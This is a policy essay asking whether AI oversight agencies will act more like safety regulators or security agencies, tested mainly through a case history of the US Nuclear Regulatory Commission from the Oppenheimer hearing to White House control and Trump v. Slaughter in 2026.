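# Are safety regulators or security agencies the better guide to how AI oversight bodies will behave?

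## Two comparisons for an AI overseer, and how to test them

An AI oversight body is a public agency that supervises the companies building artificial intelligence. It may test their models before release, demand reports from them, or decide whether they can release a model. Most of these bodies are only a few years old and have little track record, so people predict their behaviour from that of older agencies. Some look to technical-safety regulators, which set and enforce safety standards for a hazardous product or activity. US examples include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Others look to security agencies, whose main work is intelligence, surveillance, policing or defence, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI.

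In June 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress from California, proposed an independent AI safety agency modeled on the NRC. Blake Scholl, who runs the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, replied that the NRC had blocked nuclear power. Khanna (2026) repeated the comparison in September, calling for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes", with certification of models before release. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that by the end of that month he was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Whether the NRC's licensing record supports Scholl's claim is a separate question. But both men assumed that an AI agency would resemble a safety regulator, even though they disagreed about whether that would be good.

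Neither raised the fear people have when they cite the NSA or the FBI, that officials will use powers granted for safety to watch citizens or punish opponents. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) quoted a similar complaint already circulating, that there was no law, process or oversight, "Just appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out."

By then, the comparison with reactors, aircraft and medicines had been part of AI policy for about three years. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set it out at length in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wrote about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and suggested that regulators might first identify these by compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity used to train a model. They observed that firms in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking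 must get government permission before they start, report regularly afterwards and follow safety rules throughout. For AI, they considered requiring a licence to release a model widely, which they likened to the approval of medicines. This is approval regulation, under which nobody may sell or release a product until a public body has reviewed evidence and agreed.

They also considered requiring a licence to develop a model, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use their models internally. Precedents for this were rarer: experimental aircraft, and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. They hoped evaluators would examine the activations inside a running model as well as its answers. The activations, the weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour) and the training code are together called model internals, and an overseer that can examine them has a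 kind of access that the FDA never needed.

Several of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies that might have had to apply for such licences. Anderljung and colleagues still warned that rushed rules could become hard to change, that regulators without their own expertise could fall under the industry's influence, and that the power to hold back a model had "real potential for abuse" by narrow political interests or authoritarian governments. They did not rank these dangers. Ranking them requires evidence from past agencies, and those agencies must be chosen carefully.

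### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. A base rate is the share of those cases in which a given outcome occurred. Suppose a café opens on a street corner and a neighbour wonders whether it will last three years. If 60 of the last 100 cafés in the town lasted that long, the base rate is 60 per cent. But if only one of the five earlier cafés on that corner did, the base rate for the corner is 20 per cent, though a rate based on five cases is unreliable. Which rate to use depends on why cafés fail. The corner's rate is the better guide if the cause is usually the rent and the lack of passers-by, and the town's rate is better if the cause is usually the cooking.

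People who disagree about AI overseers often have different agencies in mind. Those who start from the FBI expect abuse, while those who start from the NRC expect delay, and both can point to real cases. To choose between the two comparisons, we need to know why each type of agency fails as it does, and whether an AI overseer would share the features that cause those failures.

### Ways for an agency to fail

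A regulator is captured when it consistently favours the industry it regulates over the public it exists to protect. The standard reference is *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971), in which the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. Firms try to use the state's power because they lack its ability to coerce. Stigler listed four things they want from it, namely subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. His best-known illustration is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

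That board was an economic regulator that decided which airlines could fly which routes. Stigler's other main examples (oil import quotas, truck weights, occupational licences) are also mostly about protecting incumbents from competition, so his thesis needs some adjustment before it applies to safety agencies. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, add that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article and offered no evidence that capture happens regularly. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms press a regulator to loosen its rules or leave them unenforced, as the more common pattern today. That is the form to look for in an agency that certifies aircraft or AI models.

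Moss and Carpenter also use algebra to distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and *η* the net benefit below which some other policy would serve the public better. Without capture, the regulation is worth having when *B* − *K* ≥ *η*. Capture is weak if the regulation is still worth having after subtracting *C*, and strong if it is not, so that *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*. Suppose a rule has benefits of 10 and costs of 4, and *η* is zero. If capture causes a loss of 3, the rule is still worth 3 to the public, so the capture is weak. If the loss is 7, the public is worse off than with no rule, so the capture is strong. There is a case for abolishing the rule outright only when capture is strong.

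Ossification is the hardening of rules and procedures until a regulator can no longer adapt or decide in reasonable time. The classic statement of the idea is *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992), by the legal scholar Thomas McGarity. His later testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Justice Denied* (McGarity, 2013), credits the word to E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, and describes how the hardening happens. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, originally required them only to announce a proposal, take public comments, and publish a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. A court could set the rule aside if it was "arbitrary and capricious". Then judges began to demand a reasoned reply to every material comment, Congress required analyses of the effects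 on small businesses and state budgets, and presidents added further analyses. A well-funded opponent can now attack every technical detail of a rule, and the agency has to answer every attack because one weak answer may lead a court to send the whole rule back.

McGarity's main example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. In its early years it issued standards for substances including asbestos, vinyl chloride, benzene and cotton dust. Its output fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s. By McGarity's account, output stopped altogether in 2001, and the agency produced nothing of consequence until it proposed a rule on silica dust in 2013. His argument is about writing rules, while Scholl's complaint about the NRC is about getting permission to build. An agency may be slow at one and not the other, but in both cases the procedure has grown out of proportion to the decision.

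Function creep is the gradual spread of a power, system or data set to uses beyond its original purpose, whether or not those uses are abusive. Writers on surveillance use the term constantly, but Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined it formally as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The important word is "imperceptibly", because each step looks like a small extension of the one before, and by the time anyone objects the system is doing a different job. An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate, rather than an exception, because they are so easy to turn to new tasks.

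Repurposing is narrower than function creep, and worse. It means using a power, or data gathered under it, to control people, speech or political rivals rather than for the purpose the law gave it. For example, an AI overseer might collect reports of dangerous behaviour by chatbots. It would be function creep, and perhaps a sensible use of the data, if a consumer agency started consulting the reports to check advertising claims. It would be repurposing if a minister's staff searched them for the names of journalists.

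Arguments about AI regulators often confuse political direction with repurposing. Political direction means that elected leaders or their staff control a regulator's decisions. Repurposing means using the regulator to control somebody else. A president who orders an agency to approve reactors faster is directing it, while a president who has the agency hold up an application until the applicant dismisses a critic is repurposing it. Direction makes repurposing easier, since a leader who can dictate decisions for good reasons can also dictate them for bad ones, but often it only changes how strictly an agency enforces its own rules. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of the Mine Safety and Health Administration in which Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably changed enforcement, over and above the influence of the mining companies, though nobody in the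 study used mine inspectors against the political opposition.

Lawmakers have usually tried to limit political direction of agencies by making them independent, with members whom the president cannot dismiss at will. Khanna asked for an independent agency in June. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants one too, but says in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) that Congress probably no longer has the power to create it, because the Supreme Court has recently all but ended independent agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. As a fallback, he proposes that the president publicly promise not to remove commissioners without cause, though no court could enforce the promise. Rep. Liccardo's office has called for "fire walls on political influence" at CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, in an opinion piece that doesn't explain in any detail how they would work. A new American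 overseer would therefore probably start out more open to political direction than the NRC was at its founding, even if its statute called it independent.

### The claim, and the reasons on each side

People who prefer the comparison with safety regulators claim that capture and ossification are more common than repurposing among technical-safety regulators.

There are decent reasons to expect this before looking at any cases. Safety regulators deal with firms and products. Their files hold reactor drawings, flight-test results and inspection reports, and an official who wanted to harass a political opponent would find little in them to use. They also have to justify their decisions in public. A political motive is hard to present as a technical finding, and a court may strike the finding down. Security agencies do much of their work in secret, and the Administrative Procedure Act exempts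 rules on military and foreign affairs from notice and comment (Yackee and Yackee 2012, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*). Moss and Carpenter name judicial review, the press and the comment process among the defences that have kept capture mostly weak. It is reasonable to think the same defences hinder repurposing, though Moss and Carpenter's evidence covers only capture.

But McGarity also blames these defences for ossification, and agencies that cannot get a rule through look for other ways to make policy. McGarity lists several, including guidance documents, technical manuals, "interim" rules that take effect before anyone can comment and then stay in force permanently, and decisions made case by case. These routes are quicker mainly because they give the public less notice and less chance to object. Kovacs (2018), a law professor at Rutgers, argues that as agencies and Congress lost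 the ability to act in time, presidents stepped in and made the key decisions themselves. If she is right, ossification helps to cause political direction rather than being a separate and milder problem, and it reduces the openness that was supposed to make repurposing difficult.

The main objection to the claim is that the power to license lets officials put pressure on companies. A company that cannot sell its product without approval loses money every month it waits, so an official who wants something from it can simply delay the application. The demand may have nothing to do with safety. If the company gives in, there is no refusal to appeal and no statement of reasons for a judge to review. Stigler saw this side of regulation, although readers remember him for the other. He wrote that the state's power can "selectively help or hurt" an industry, and that part of the problem of regulation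 is to explain when the state singles out an industry "to be used for alien purposes". Carrigan and Coglianese mention later work on this idea, including a 1987 article by Fred McChesney on how politicians use regulation to extract payments and favours from firms.

How much this leverage matters to the wider public depends on what the firm can offer. A reactor builder under pressure can offer money or political support. A company that carries other people's speech can suppress it, and one that stores its customers' private conversations can hand them over.

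The objection also affects how to read any count of cases. A ten-year wait for a reactor permit leaves a long paper trail, as does a rule watered down by industry lobbyists, but a firm that quietly does as it is told leaves almost none. If the record contains few cases of repurposing by safety regulators, they may be rare or may seldom come to light, and the second possibility can never be fully ruled out.

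### What researchers have counted so far

Nobody appears to have compared how often capture, ossification and repurposing occur across a set of agencies, and the research on each is uneven.

Scholars have written a great deal about capture but have measured it little. Moss and Carpenter quote Richard Posner's 1974 remark that empirical research on the subject had "not been systematic" and Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 verdict that evidence was "scarce", which they considered still broadly correct, though less so each year. They read the evidence as showing that most agencies suffer at most from weak capture and that strong capture is probably rare, but this is an informed judgement, not a measured rate. Capture is hard to measure partly because calling a regulator captured means saying it has departed from the public interest, and people disagree about what the public interest is. *Regulatory Capture's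 Self‐Serving Application* concludes that an objective way to identify capture has eluded scholars for years. It instead asks interest groups which agencies they regard as captured, which produces data about accusations of capture.

Ossification is easier to measure by counting. Yackee and Yackee collected every rule that US Department of the Interior agencies proposed or issued through notice and comment from 1950 to 1990, and compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in. If the thesis held, the later period should have had fewer rules, more abandoned proposals and longer delays. They found the evidence for a serious or widespread problem mixed at best and fairly weak overall. Agencies in the later period still issued many rules, and relatively quickly. Their earlier study of agencies across the federal government, covering the 1980s to 2006,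 had much the same result.

McGarity replied by narrowing the claim. He conceded that the process works reasonably well for routine business, such as the hundreds of pesticide tolerances that the Environmental Protection Agency sets each year. He maintained that it fails for "high stakes" rules, where an agency is starting a new programme or setting a costly precedent and the industry is ready to spend heavily on resistance. The dispute is about which rules make the right comparison, and for AI McGarity's choice fits better. The first binding rules for frontier models would start a new programme, set a costly precedent and meet resistance from some of the richest companies in the world. An average over thousands of minor Interior Department rules is a poor guide to how long those AI rules would take. But McGarity's narrower claim rests on examples he chose himself, and nobody has tested it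 as Yackee and Yackee tested the broad one.

No comparable count exists for repurposing by safety regulators, so the cases have to come from the histories of individual agencies.

### A rule for coding cases

Work of that kind is easy to get wrong. Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think that capture is "very commonly misdiagnosed", and they trace one famous piece of evidence to its source. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, but it proves only that one observer with a stake in the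 matter expected them to.

The remedy is to put the same questions to every case, whichever agency it comes from:

- **Legal power.** What did the law allow the agency to do?
- **Intended use.** For what purpose did lawmakers grant the power?
- **Actual use.** What did officials do with it, on the evidence of documents, court findings or testimony?
- **Who bore the effect.** Was it the firms under regulation, their customers, the public at large, or particular speakers and opponents?
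- **What stopped it.** Did a court, the legislature, the press, the agency's own staff or nobody at all bring it to an end?

Olney's letter supplies nothing under "actual use", so it cannot count as a case of capture.

The answers determine which label a case gets, and some cases will get two. Capture requires evidence that the industry's influence moved a decision against the public interest. A decision that merely suits a company is not enough. Moss and Carpenter cite Nolan McCarty's work on complex fields, where regulators honestly pursuing the public interest may still appear to favour industry because they depend on it for specialised information. AI is such a field, so false alarms about capture are likely. To count as ossification, a decision or the revision of an outdated rule must have taken far longer than the statute or the hazard allowed. Repurposing requires a target that the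 safety purpose does not explain, such as a person, a publication or a rival. An order from the White House counts only as political direction unless there is also such a target. If a power or a data set has gradually been put to new uses without such a target, the case is function creep.

Cases where officials tried to misuse a power but a judge or a reluctant employee stopped them should be recorded separately from cases where the misuse succeeded. Leaving out the failed attempts would hide how strong the temptation was and which safeguard worked.

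## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: from secrecy to slow licensing to White House direction

The NRC licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors in the United States, and it is the agency Khanna would copy for AI. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), was both a safety regulator and a security agency. The AEC took over the wartime bomb programme from the Army in January 1947, and it built nuclear weapons and guarded their secrets. After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the AEC also promoted the industry and licensed its reactors.

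### Restricted data and the Oppenheimer hearing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret called restricted data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. Unlike most government secrets, which an official has to classify, restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a physicist with no government job works it out from published papers. Access required a clearance, and the Act required the FBI to investigate each applicant's character, associations and loyalty. As a result, the AEC both managed nuclear technology and held police files on the people who worked in it.

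J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he chaired the AEC's scientific advisory committee when it advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, then an AEC commissioner, argued for the programme, and in 1953 he became the AEC's chairman. That December the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance and sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his ties to Communists before and during the war, which the AEC had largely known about when it cleared him in 1947, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

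During the hearing in April and May 1954, the AEC's lawyer drew on classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. The FBI was tapping Oppenheimer's telephone and passed reports of his conversations with those lawyers to the AEC. The three-member hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed, four to one, on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

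This is a case of repurposing. Congress had given the AEC power over clearances to keep secrets from spies, but Strauss used it to get rid of Oppenheimer, an adviser whose advice he disliked, and nobody stopped him. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died. It is not a perfectly clean case, because Oppenheimer had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and such a lie is an ordinary reason to refuse a clearance. But if secrecy had been the only concern, the AEC could have let his contract lapse and stopped consulting him.

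The AEC's other conflict, between promoting reactors and judging their safety, brought it down. In the mid-1960s its experts updated an earlier estimate of the damage from a severe reactor accident. The new figures were much worse, and the AEC withheld the work until 1973. Congress abolished the agency in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The NRC opened in January 1975 to oversee civilian safety, while weapons, research and the promotion of nuclear power went to a separate agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

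Most of the power over restricted data went with the weapons program to what became the Energy Department. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article for several months, until similar material appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case. The secrets belonged to the Energy Department, and the NRC had no part in the dispute. The NRC kept clearance files on its own staff and records of plant workers' radiation doses, but little else that an official could use against a private citizen.

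### Why so few reactors followed

The United States had about 55 working reactors at the end of 1974 and 112 in 1990. Utilities had ordered all the additional reactors before the NRC existed. Only two reactors have gone from first application to commercial operation under the NRC, units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024. That is the strongest evidence for Scholl's claim that the agency blocked nuclear power.

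The experience of NuScale, which designs small reactors, supports him too. NuScale applied for design approval at the end of 2016. NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and formal certification followed in early 2023. By then NuScale had put more than $500 million and two million working hours into the design and an application of about 12,000 pages. The NRC also bills applicants roughly $300 an hour for its reviewers' time. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) wants Congress to reduce or abolish the application fees and fund the work from general taxation.

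Delay costs a utility most once construction has begun, because it is paying interest on the money it borrowed to build. A utility that has borrowed $5 billion at 8 per cent pays $400 million in interest for every year its plant is unfinished. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC required changes at plants that were already half built, and many of those that opened in the late 1980s had taken more than ten years to build.

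The NRC's defenders blame cheap natural gas and a lack of financing instead. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, who calls the present overhaul "an experiment to test the tech bros' theory" that overregulation held the industry back. The timing of earlier cancellations gives Lyman some support. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they had begun cancelling well before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand grew more slowly than forecast and borrowing became expensive.

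Recent projects also failed or overran after the NRC had approved them. Vogtle's owners applied in 2008 and received their licence in February 2012, a little under four years later. Construction then took more than eleven years, and the cost passed $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate. In South Carolina, two utilities with NRC licences abandoned two half-built reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. NuScale already had its certificate when its first project collapsed in November 2023. The expected price of the power had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, and too few towns wanted to buy it.

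These cases do not clear the NRC completely. Work on Vogtle's foundations stopped for months in 2012 because the steel reinforcement did not match the certified design, and the owners needed a licence amendment. Regulation and finance are also hard to separate, since lenders charge more when they cannot tell how long approval will take. And nobody can count the companies that never applied because they expected a long wait. Still, "blocked" is too strong. NuScale's six years look like ossification, but Vogtle's four-year licence review is harder to describe that way and was a small part of what went wrong there.

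The agency was also getting faster before the White House stepped in. In December 2023 it granted a construction permit for a test reactor in Tennessee, a little over two years after the application. Judi Greenwald, who runs the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear think tank, told Camacho that Trump's officials had arrived believing the NRC was the problem and "didn't realize that NRC was already making a lot of progress".

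### Davis-Besse, and inspectors who avoid a fight

The NRC has also faced the opposite complaint, that it is too easy on the companies it inspects. In 2001 workers at a South Carolina plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the owners of similar plants to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for late March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but dropped it and settled for a shutdown in mid-February.

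Workers who examined the vessel's lid that March found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized cavity through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure water.

The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the staff had made their decision in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The staff had in effect demanded proof that a plant was dangerous before they would close it, although the law allows a plant to run only if there is reasonable assurance that it is safe. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman at the time, rejected the finding about money and defended the decision as a technical judgement. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about the state of the lid, and in 2006 it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

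So the staff were partly deceived, but the inspector general's report provides evidence that a company's interests influenced an actual decision, which Olney's letter did not. That makes Davis-Besse a case of capture. In Moss and Carpenter's terms the capture was weak, because the public was better off with a lenient NRC than with none.

One plant cannot establish a pattern, but the political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer looked for one in *Flexing Muscle* (2005). In their model, political spending can help a company without buying a favour, because it shows the regulator that the company is willing and able to fight unwelcome decisions through its political allies. The regulator can enforce only so much, and a case against such a company takes more effort than a case against one that spends less. It therefore monitors the big spenders less closely, which lets them break more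 rules.

It follows that large donors should comply less than small ones and still face less monitoring, and that companies whose problems are already public should cut their political spending. Gordon and Hafer tested both predictions using NRC inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants and the political spending of their parent companies. They found strong evidence for the first and qualified support for the second.

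The result is a correlation, and big donors may differ from small ones in other ways that affect inspections. But the first prediction is unusual, which makes it harder to explain by such differences. If donors had better-run plants, less monitoring would make sense, but their compliance would be better, not worse. The model also doesn't require corrupt inspectors, since officials who never take a call from a donor can still learn which companies are difficult to confront.

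### White House control since 2025

Until 2025, presidents influenced the NRC mainly by choosing its five commissioners and its chair. That February, Trump signed an order requiring independent agencies to submit their rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). OIRA had long reviewed the rules of cabinet departments but had mostly left independent agencies alone. NPR's *Trump tightens control of independent agency overseeing nuclear safety* reported in May 2025 that the commissioners now vote on rules in a closed session and then send them to OIRA, which has up to 90 days to review and change them. The commissioners used to vote on draft and final rules in public and give their reasons. Now the public sees the votes only once a rule is final. The NRC told Camacho that the president decides if the NRC and OIRA cannot agree.

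This has delayed some rules. In May 2025 the commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule for fusion energy. OIRA received it that July and still had it in February 2026. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a final rule on alternatives to credit ratings had spent 358 days at OIRA by 1 September 2026, about four times the limit. Kovacs argued that presidents step in when agencies have become too slow to act, but at the NRC the president's intervention has also caused delay.

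On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission". He gave the agency nine months to propose a wholesale revision of its regulations and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish it, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. He also set 18-month limits for reviewing reactor designs and told the NRC to reconsider its radiation standards. The NRC was to examine only new risks in designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested.

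Three weeks later, the White House fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in a two-sentence email. Trump had appointed Hanson in 2020, and Biden had made him chair. The Atomic Energy Act allows a president to remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but the White House alleged none of these. A spokesperson told reporters that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (Behr, 2025, *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership*). Camacho adds that Hanson had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce.

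Meserve, long retired from the NRC, said the firing would lead people to ask whether politics had affected the agency's safety decisions. Some supporters of nuclear power also disliked the firing. The American Nuclear Society warned that arbitrary removals would create uncertainty and could delay new reactors. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, which had welcomed Trump's orders, told Behr that a commission with only three members tends to work more slowly because one member can deny the others a quorum.

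The agency lost more than 10 per cent of its staff in the year after Trump took office. About a third of those who left took buyouts, and the NRC fired others, including its most senior manager. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long wanted lighter rules, resigned that summer. Camacho reports that she had attended a White House meeting where Trump's personnel director made clear that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, was in charge of nuclear policy. The executive order had also placed a representative of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency inside the NRC, and several officials described him as carrying out Wright's wishes. Two Energy Department officials said he did not tell commissioners how to vote on particular matters.

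An Energy Department lawyer, Seth Cohen, sits on the committee that steers the NRC's overhaul. David Wright, who chaired the NRC in 2025, told senators that Cohen had expected the agency to "sort of rubber-stamp" designs the two departments had approved, and that he had refused. Another person who knew about the meeting told Camacho instead that Cohen had only proposed that NRC staff join the Energy Department's reviews so that the two agencies could review designs at the same time. The NRC issued guidance along those lines in January 2026. Stephen Burns, an NRC chair under Obama who otherwise criticizes the White House's role, called the guidance a good thing.

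Whichever account is right, the department that promotes nuclear power now helps direct the agency that regulates it. Congress separated promotion and regulation in 1974 to prevent this.

Administration officials say that voters elect a president to run the executive branch and that every agency in it should answer to someone. They also say that excessive rules held back nuclear power for decades and that data centres and factories now need much more electricity. Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute agreed in part, telling NPR that the NRC had taken "an extremely conservative view" of its duty to protect the public, but he doubted that cutting staff or adding a White House review would speed anything up.

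### The rules of 2026

As of March 2026, the NRC planned to publish 21 proposed rules by July and was preparing six more final rules, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The dispute over radiation shows how far the White House got its way.

The NRC bases its radiation limits on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. If that is right, every reduction in dose does some good, even below the legal limit. For about fifty years the NRC has therefore also required companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Trump's order described both the model and the ALARA principle as lacking a "sound scientific basis".

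The NRC kept the model and proposed to drop the principle. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the agency's conclusion that the model "continues to be the most appropriate" basis for protection and that no alternative is ready for use. The NRC argued that companies had come to read the principle's "reasonably achievable" as "possible", and so spent a great deal for little gain in health. The basic limits would stay at 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. Below the worker limit, a company could refuse further protection because of cost, and the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable threshold. At that threshold, a shield that saved 20 workers 0.05 rem each would save one person-rem in total, so the company could decline to buy it if it cost more than $5,200.

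Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, compares ALARA to telling drivers to stay under 55 miles an hour and also to go as slowly as they reasonably can. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, also prefers fixed numbers. Lyman objects that the principle, whatever its faults, has brought doses down to very low levels. The proposal would also let companies seek permission for some workers to receive 10 rem in a year, with a limit of 25 rem over five years. Caffrey said she would accept 10 rem occasionally but not every year of her career.

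The ALARA rule was still only a proposal when comments closed on 31 August 2026, and Michigan Public expected it to take effect in early 2027 at the soonest. Other changes came faster, and on 22 October the NRC finalized a rule that Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) called the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations under the order. Applicants for a commercial licence may now rely on the results of Energy Department and military demonstration reactors. They must still show that they meet the NRC's own requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that affect safety, so on paper approval is not automatic. Burns said the real test would be how the NRC treats a design that another department has already approved.

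A week later the agency set timetables for contested hearings, where opponents challenge a licence. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most should now end in about a year, while earlier ones often took several years. Hearings will begin soon after the NRC admits an objection, without waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. Some of the pressure for this change came from Congress, through the ADVANCE Act of 2024.

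In November the NRC announced a third rule, which limits its independent committee of reactor-safety experts to safety-significant questions, especially those raised by new technology. The committee's chairman endorsed the rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The Energy Innovation Reform Project had recommended much the same limit in July, although it opposes sweeping change at the NRC. Several of these rules, taken individually, are reforms that people had wanted for years. The objection is to who decided on them and how much was decided in private.

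There is little sign so far that the NRC has stopped enforcing its rules. The law firm Morgan Lewis found that it issued 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, slightly above the five-year average and down from 73 the year before. Public comment also still has some effect. The NRC withdrew a plan to let its requirements on aircraft impacts expire after many people objected, and later adopted a conditional version.

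### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Hanson's dismissal looked unlawful in June 2025, but a Supreme Court ruling a year later removed most of the legal basis for that view. In March 2025, Trump had fired the two Democratic commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, without citing any of the causes the law required. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and the Court ruled against her 6–3 on 29 June 2026.

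In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that officials who use that power act as the president's assistants. He concluded that the president must be able to dismiss them at will, or voters could not hold anyone responsible for what they do. He also denied that independence takes politics out of regulation, arguing that officials free of the president often become more subservient to Congress.

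The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners on the theory that they exercised no executive power. The majority held that writing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing companies are all executive acts.

Justice Sotomayor answered in dissent that the Constitution contains no clause on removal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Reserve's governors by five votes to four, because of a distinct tradition dating to the country's first national banks.

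The Court ruled only on the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now on "precarious legal footing". The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) goes further and lists the NRC among the agencies the decision covers. That seems right, because the NRC makes binding rules, judges disputes and penalises companies, and has no historical predecessor like the First Bank of the United States. The National Law Review also points out that a president can now fire an agency head who refuses to send a rule to OIRA.

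The NRC's record is therefore a weaker guide than it was. From 1975 to 2024, a president who wanted the agency to hurt an opponent would have needed the help of commissioners he could not lawfully dismiss for refusing. If few presidents tried, one reason may be that they expected to fail. Commissioners who refuse can now lose their jobs immediately, so the agency's good behaviour in those years is poor evidence of how it will behave today.

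But job protection cannot explain the whole record. AEC commissioners had the same protection in 1954, and four of them, led by their chairman, voted against Oppenheimer. After the AEC was split in 1974, NRC commissioners had the same protection but far fewer secrets and files on scientists. If the NRC has stayed out of political persecution mainly because it has little to persecute people with, *Slaughter* changes less than it first appears to.

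Other safeguards remain after the ruling. A company that loses a licensing decision can still challenge it in court, and since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of its own statute. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts, though the agency might then struggle to act at all.

### Direction, so far

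Nothing on record since 2025 amounts to repurposing the NRC's powers. White House review, the deadlines and the new radiation policy are political direction, because they still concern reactors and change only how strictly the agency regulates them. Hanson's case comes closest to repurposing, if Trump fired him for criticising the staff cuts. But Trump used the president's own power, and nobody used an NRC licence, inspection or file against Hanson. The Energy Department's role looks more like a route to capture, since the department promotes the industry and has a say in its rules.

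This verdict depends on what has been made public. Three serving officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. Lyman says outsiders cannot know how much influence OIRA has, because it reviews the drafts in private.

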